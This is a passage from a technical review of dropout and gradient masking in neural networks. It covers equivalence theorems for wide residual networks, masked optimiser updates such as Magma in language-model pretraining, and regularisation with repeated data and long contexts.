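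Gradient masking alone came close to the test loss of ordinary dropout. Early in training, dropout, gradient masking and the version with independent forward and backward masks had matching loss curves, so gradient masking accounts for all of dropout's early speed-up. Masking the forward pass didn't help, and sometimes hurt, unless the backward pass used the same masks.

That last result also shows that the penalty still matters at this width. Ordinary dropout did better than two independent masks, and by definition the two methods differ only by the penalty, although β was only about 0.0003 to 0.0004. The theorem compares the methods over a fixed number of steps, and a weak effect can add up over 40,000 steps.

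Gradient masking does not always help. In a second experiment, networks of up to 5,000 units were trained on 500 examples labelled by a teacher network. The weights under dropout stayed closer to those under gradient masking than to those under plain gradient descent, as the theorem predicts. But plain gradient descent and gradient masking performed almost identically, and both did better than dropout. An older method, the dropout boosting of Warde-Farley and colleagues, also combined masks with the full network's error, and on average it did no better than training without dropout.

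### Deep residual networks

Maass and Chizat consider a residual network with L blocks, each of which adds the average of m units' contributions, divided by L, to the signal passing through. A unit may be a hidden unit or a head of a Transformer's attention block, the component that combines information from different positions in a text. With independent masks for all units, they prove that dropout and gradient masking stay close together. If both start from the same weights and use the same masks, the largest difference between them, in any unit's weights or in the signal at any depth, is with high probability at most a constant times

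1/L + 1/√(Lm),

ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 50 blocks of 1,000 units, this is 0.02 + 0.004 before the constant.

The masks average out over depth as well as width. The signal is a sum of many small, independently masked contributions, so its relative fluctuation is about √(q/(pLm)). The penalty fades because each unit supplies only about 1/(Lm) of the total. The proof is harder for later steps, when the weights already depend on earlier masks.

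The theorem assumes that each unit computes a smooth function with bounded slopes. This leaves out ordinary blocks with two layers of weights, although Maass and Chizat expect the proof to extend to them. The theorem also assumes a finite data set and a keep probability that does not change with the size of the network. The constant in the bound grows with training time and depends on the dimension D of the signal between blocks. An informal calculation replaces 1/√(Lm) with √(D/(Lm)), which is 0.14 for 50 blocks if D equals m.

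Stochastic depth drops whole blocks, so its noise averages out only over depth. With D = 1,000 and L = 50 blocks, the corresponding term is √(D/L), or about 4.5, which is too large to guarantee anything. Maass and Chizat note that this term is rarely small for networks of practical shape.

The equivalence between dropout and gradient masking has two exceptions. Dropout on the layer that turns inputs into vectors, or on the output layer, does not average out, because no later sum over many units dilutes those masks. The matching form of gradient masking has to keep them in the forward pass. The equivalence also fails if the contributions of a layer's m units are weighted by 1/√m, as in the standard theory of lazy training, instead of 1/m. The squares of m contributions of size 1/√m add up to about 1 at any width, so the variance from the masks does not vanish.

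Maass and Chizat checked the theorem on the digits 4 and 7, using networks of 8 to 1,024 blocks with 8 to 1,024 units per block. The distance between dropout and gradient masking shrank as 1/√(Lm). The two methods had nearly the same test losses, which differed from those of training without masks. Each run lasted only 200 steps, less than two passes through 8,000 images, so the experiment tests the equivalence but not any effect on overfitting.

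Gradient masking adds no penalty to the average step. It also trains every unit on the error of the full network, so nothing discourages a unit from relying on particular other units. If dropout follows the same path as gradient masking in the limit of very wide and deep networks, neither of the main explanations of dropout, the penalty and the prevention of co-adaptation, can explain its benefit there.

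### Why masked updates might help

Chizat and colleagues suggest that masking allows some units to take larger steps than the curvature of the loss would normally permit. The loss falls in one step as long as the learning rate τ is at most

A/(B + C/p),

where A measures how steeply the loss falls, B the curvature due to the change in the network's output, and C the curvature of the individual units' functions. Masking leaves the B term alone because the output depends on the average step over all units. It multiplies the C term by 1/p because each unit's step varies.

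Experiments typically find that B is much larger than C. With A = B = 1 and C = 0.01, the largest learning rate is 0.99 without masks and 0.91 with p = 0.1. But at p = 0.1, each kept unit moves by 0.91/0.1 = 9.1, about nine times as far as any unit could move without masks.

Masking also averages over time. With p = 0.1, each unit is updated once every ten steps on average, so at any moment the layer's units were last updated at many different times. Chizat and colleagues show that this smooths the network's tangent kernel, which measures how much a small step on one example changes the output on another. In the limit, the kernel is a moving average over past steps, with exponentially smaller weights for older ones.

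Both arguments are about the path training takes, and neither shows that the trained network does better on new data. In linear regression, gradient masking ends at the ordinary least-squares solution.

### Masked updates in language-model pretraining

The strongest evidence that masking helps comes from Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*. They trained language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. An optimiser such as Adam or RMSProp computed an update for every parameter, then a random mask cancelled each block's update with probability 1/2 and doubled the remaining updates. For a model with 130 million parameters trained with RMSProp, masking lowered the perplexity from 22.64 to 21.81. Masking single columns or parameters instead of blocks gave almost the same perplexity, 21.78 and 21.73 respectively.

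Their main method, Magma, also shrinks an update when the current gradient disagrees with the running average of past gradients. Perplexity on held-out text was:

| Optimiser | 60 million parameters | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.79 | 24.77 | 18.42 | 16.35 |
| Adam with Magma | 29.09 | 22.08 | 16.41 | 13.71 |
| RMSProp | 29.29 | 22.64 | 17.47 | Diverged |
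| RMSProp with Magma | 28.55 | 21.66 | 16.16 | 13.19 |
| Muon, a recent optimiser | 28.93 | 22.34 | 17.09 | 14.52 |

Part of the gain could come from smaller steps. Magma multiplies each update by a factor between about 0.38 and 0.62 and cancels half of the updates, so the average step is only about a quarter of the optimiser's own. Joo and colleagues chose each learning rate from five values spaced two to five times apart, a grid coarse enough to miss the best rate for some optimisers. Step size cannot explain the gain in the plain masking experiment, which left the average step unchanged.

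Joo and colleagues explain the benefit by curvature. On average, the loss after a masked step exceeds the loss after a full step by about

(q/(2p)) × sum over blocks of ΔᵀHΔ,

where Δ is a block's update and H contains the second derivatives of the loss within that block. They interpret this as a regulariser that steers training towards flat regions. But the algorithm does not minimise this extra term. Taken alone, the formula means that where the loss curves upwards, a masked step lowers it less than a full step does. Any benefit has to come from the effect of many steps, which the formula does not describe.

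Magma probably helps pretraining by speeding up optimisation rather than by improving generalisation. The longest run processed about 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than the data set contains, so overfitting was unlikely. Magma also reached a lower loss than AdamW, a variant of Adam, on a nine-variable quadratic function whose blocks mixed steep and shallow directions. That test involves no generalisation because there is no new data. On CIFAR-10, where an image classifier was trained on the same photographs for 100 epochs, Magma did not improve on AdamW.

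### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Dropout has become less common in language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a drop probability of 0.1, but LLaMA's developers later reported no dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning found that dropout makes single-pass pretraining worse. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, a drop probability of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, but training was still slower and less stable than without dropout.

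They also edited facts stored in their BERT models. One editing method succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change together.

These results seem to conflict with those of Joo and colleagues. The theorem for residual networks treats dropout and masked updates as equivalent, but dropout harms single-pass pretraining and masked updates help it. One likely reason is that the theorem uses a single mask per step for all the training data, as Joo and colleagues do, while Transformers normally use a new mask for every token.

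If a batch contains four texts of 2,048 tokens, as in the 1.4-billion-parameter runs, and all tokens contribute equally to a unit's gradient, dropout with q = 0.3 changes the size of the unit's update by only about 0.7%, because the tokens' separate masks average out. With a single mask for the whole batch, the update is either zero or 1.43 times its usual size. Dropout in a Transformer is therefore a weak form of gradient masking, and the harm that Liu, Bauer and Manning measured probably comes from the other two effects, propagation noise and the penalty. Maass and Chizat also suspect that these two effects are undesirable in large networks.

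The case for dropout is stronger when a model sees the same text many times. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) recommended dropout for this setting. But even with a suitable drop probability, a model trained for 256 epochs on about 134 million tokens did much worse than one trained without dropout on fresh text.

Later experiments show how much a model must repeat its training data before there is overfitting for dropout to prevent. Chai and Xiong (2026) report in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token seen a second time is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. With a fixed set of texts, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with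 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 epochs, at 4.015, and then rose steadily.

Most recent work on repeated text uses regularisers other than dropout on hidden units:

- **Weight decay.** *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best weight decay is 30 times the usual strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that stronger weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and number of epochs, lowered the held-out loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.
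- **Noise on the input.** Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones and lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. Hiding 15% of the tokens instead gave 3.910. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, computed on partly hidden text, to strong weight decay. The gain was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text.

Hiding input tokens is close to dropout on the input layer, one of the exceptions in Maass and Chizat's theorem. Hiding a token changes the example itself, and averaging over many units cannot remove that change. Hiding tokens can therefore still regularise networks so large that dropout on the hidden layers reduces to gradient masking.

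Dropout may also help with text longer than any seen in training. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained models with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With weight decay, performance on the longer texts peaked early and then collapsed. Without weight decay, the decline came later, and a modified form of dropout prevented most of it. These findings are compatible with the results on repeated text, where weight decay lowered the loss on new text of the usual length.

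Vasylenko and colleagues also found a fault in the usual placement of dropout in Transformers. Masks act on a block's output, which then joins the main signal and passes through a normalisation layer. The masks make the signal larger on average, so normalisation shrinks its mean during training but not at test time. The factor is about

1/√(1 + (q/p)κ),

where κ is the masked output's share of the signal's mean square. With q = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the mean is 3% too low in training. Applying the masks after normalisation removes this mismatch in the mean but still inflates the variance, which their modified dropout largely corrects. The mismatch becomes negligible if each block supplies only a small share of the signal, as in Maass and Chizat's limit.

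### What remains of the penalty at finite width

Several experiments show that the penalty matters in real networks, which are finite. Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over 32 masks per example, which almost eliminated both gradient masking and propagation noise, yet dropout kept most of its benefit. Zhang and Xu matched dropout's accuracy in a network with 1,000 hidden units by adding the penalty to the loss.

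The penalty depends on the weights as well as the width. In Chizat and colleagues' scaling, it is q/(pm) times the average of gⱼ². The theorem assumes that gⱼ stays bounded as m grows, but a trained network can have large contributions gⱼ that cancel in the output. With 4,000 units and p = 1/2, contributions of 1 give a penalty of 0.00025, while contributions of 20 and −20 give 0.1 even if the output is small.

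The penalty also has more influence late in training. Once the network fits an example exactly, y − f is zero, so the ordinary step and the gradient-masking step are zero too, and only propagation noise and the penalty can still move the weights. This drift is slow in wide layers because the penalty step shrinks as 1/m. It therefore matters in runs of hundreds of epochs on a small data set, but hardly at all in a single pass over a large one.

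A lower keep probability can compensate for width at moderate sizes. In the film-rating experiments, results were best with q/(pm) close to 0.004, which a layer of 4,000 units reaches at p of about 0.06. The steps of kept units are then 17 times the learning rate, compared with twice the learning rate at p = 1/2, so keeping them the same size requires a learning rate about eight times lower. This slows training but is possible at that width. As the layer gets wider, however, the required reduction grows without limit.

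The generalisation bounds built on the penalty hold at any width, because they apply to whatever weights training reaches. Arora and colleagues' bound depends on the sum of the units' flows, which does not vanish as the layer gets wider. But in a very wide layer the penalty has almost no effect on training, so dropout no longer steers the weights towards values that make the bound small.
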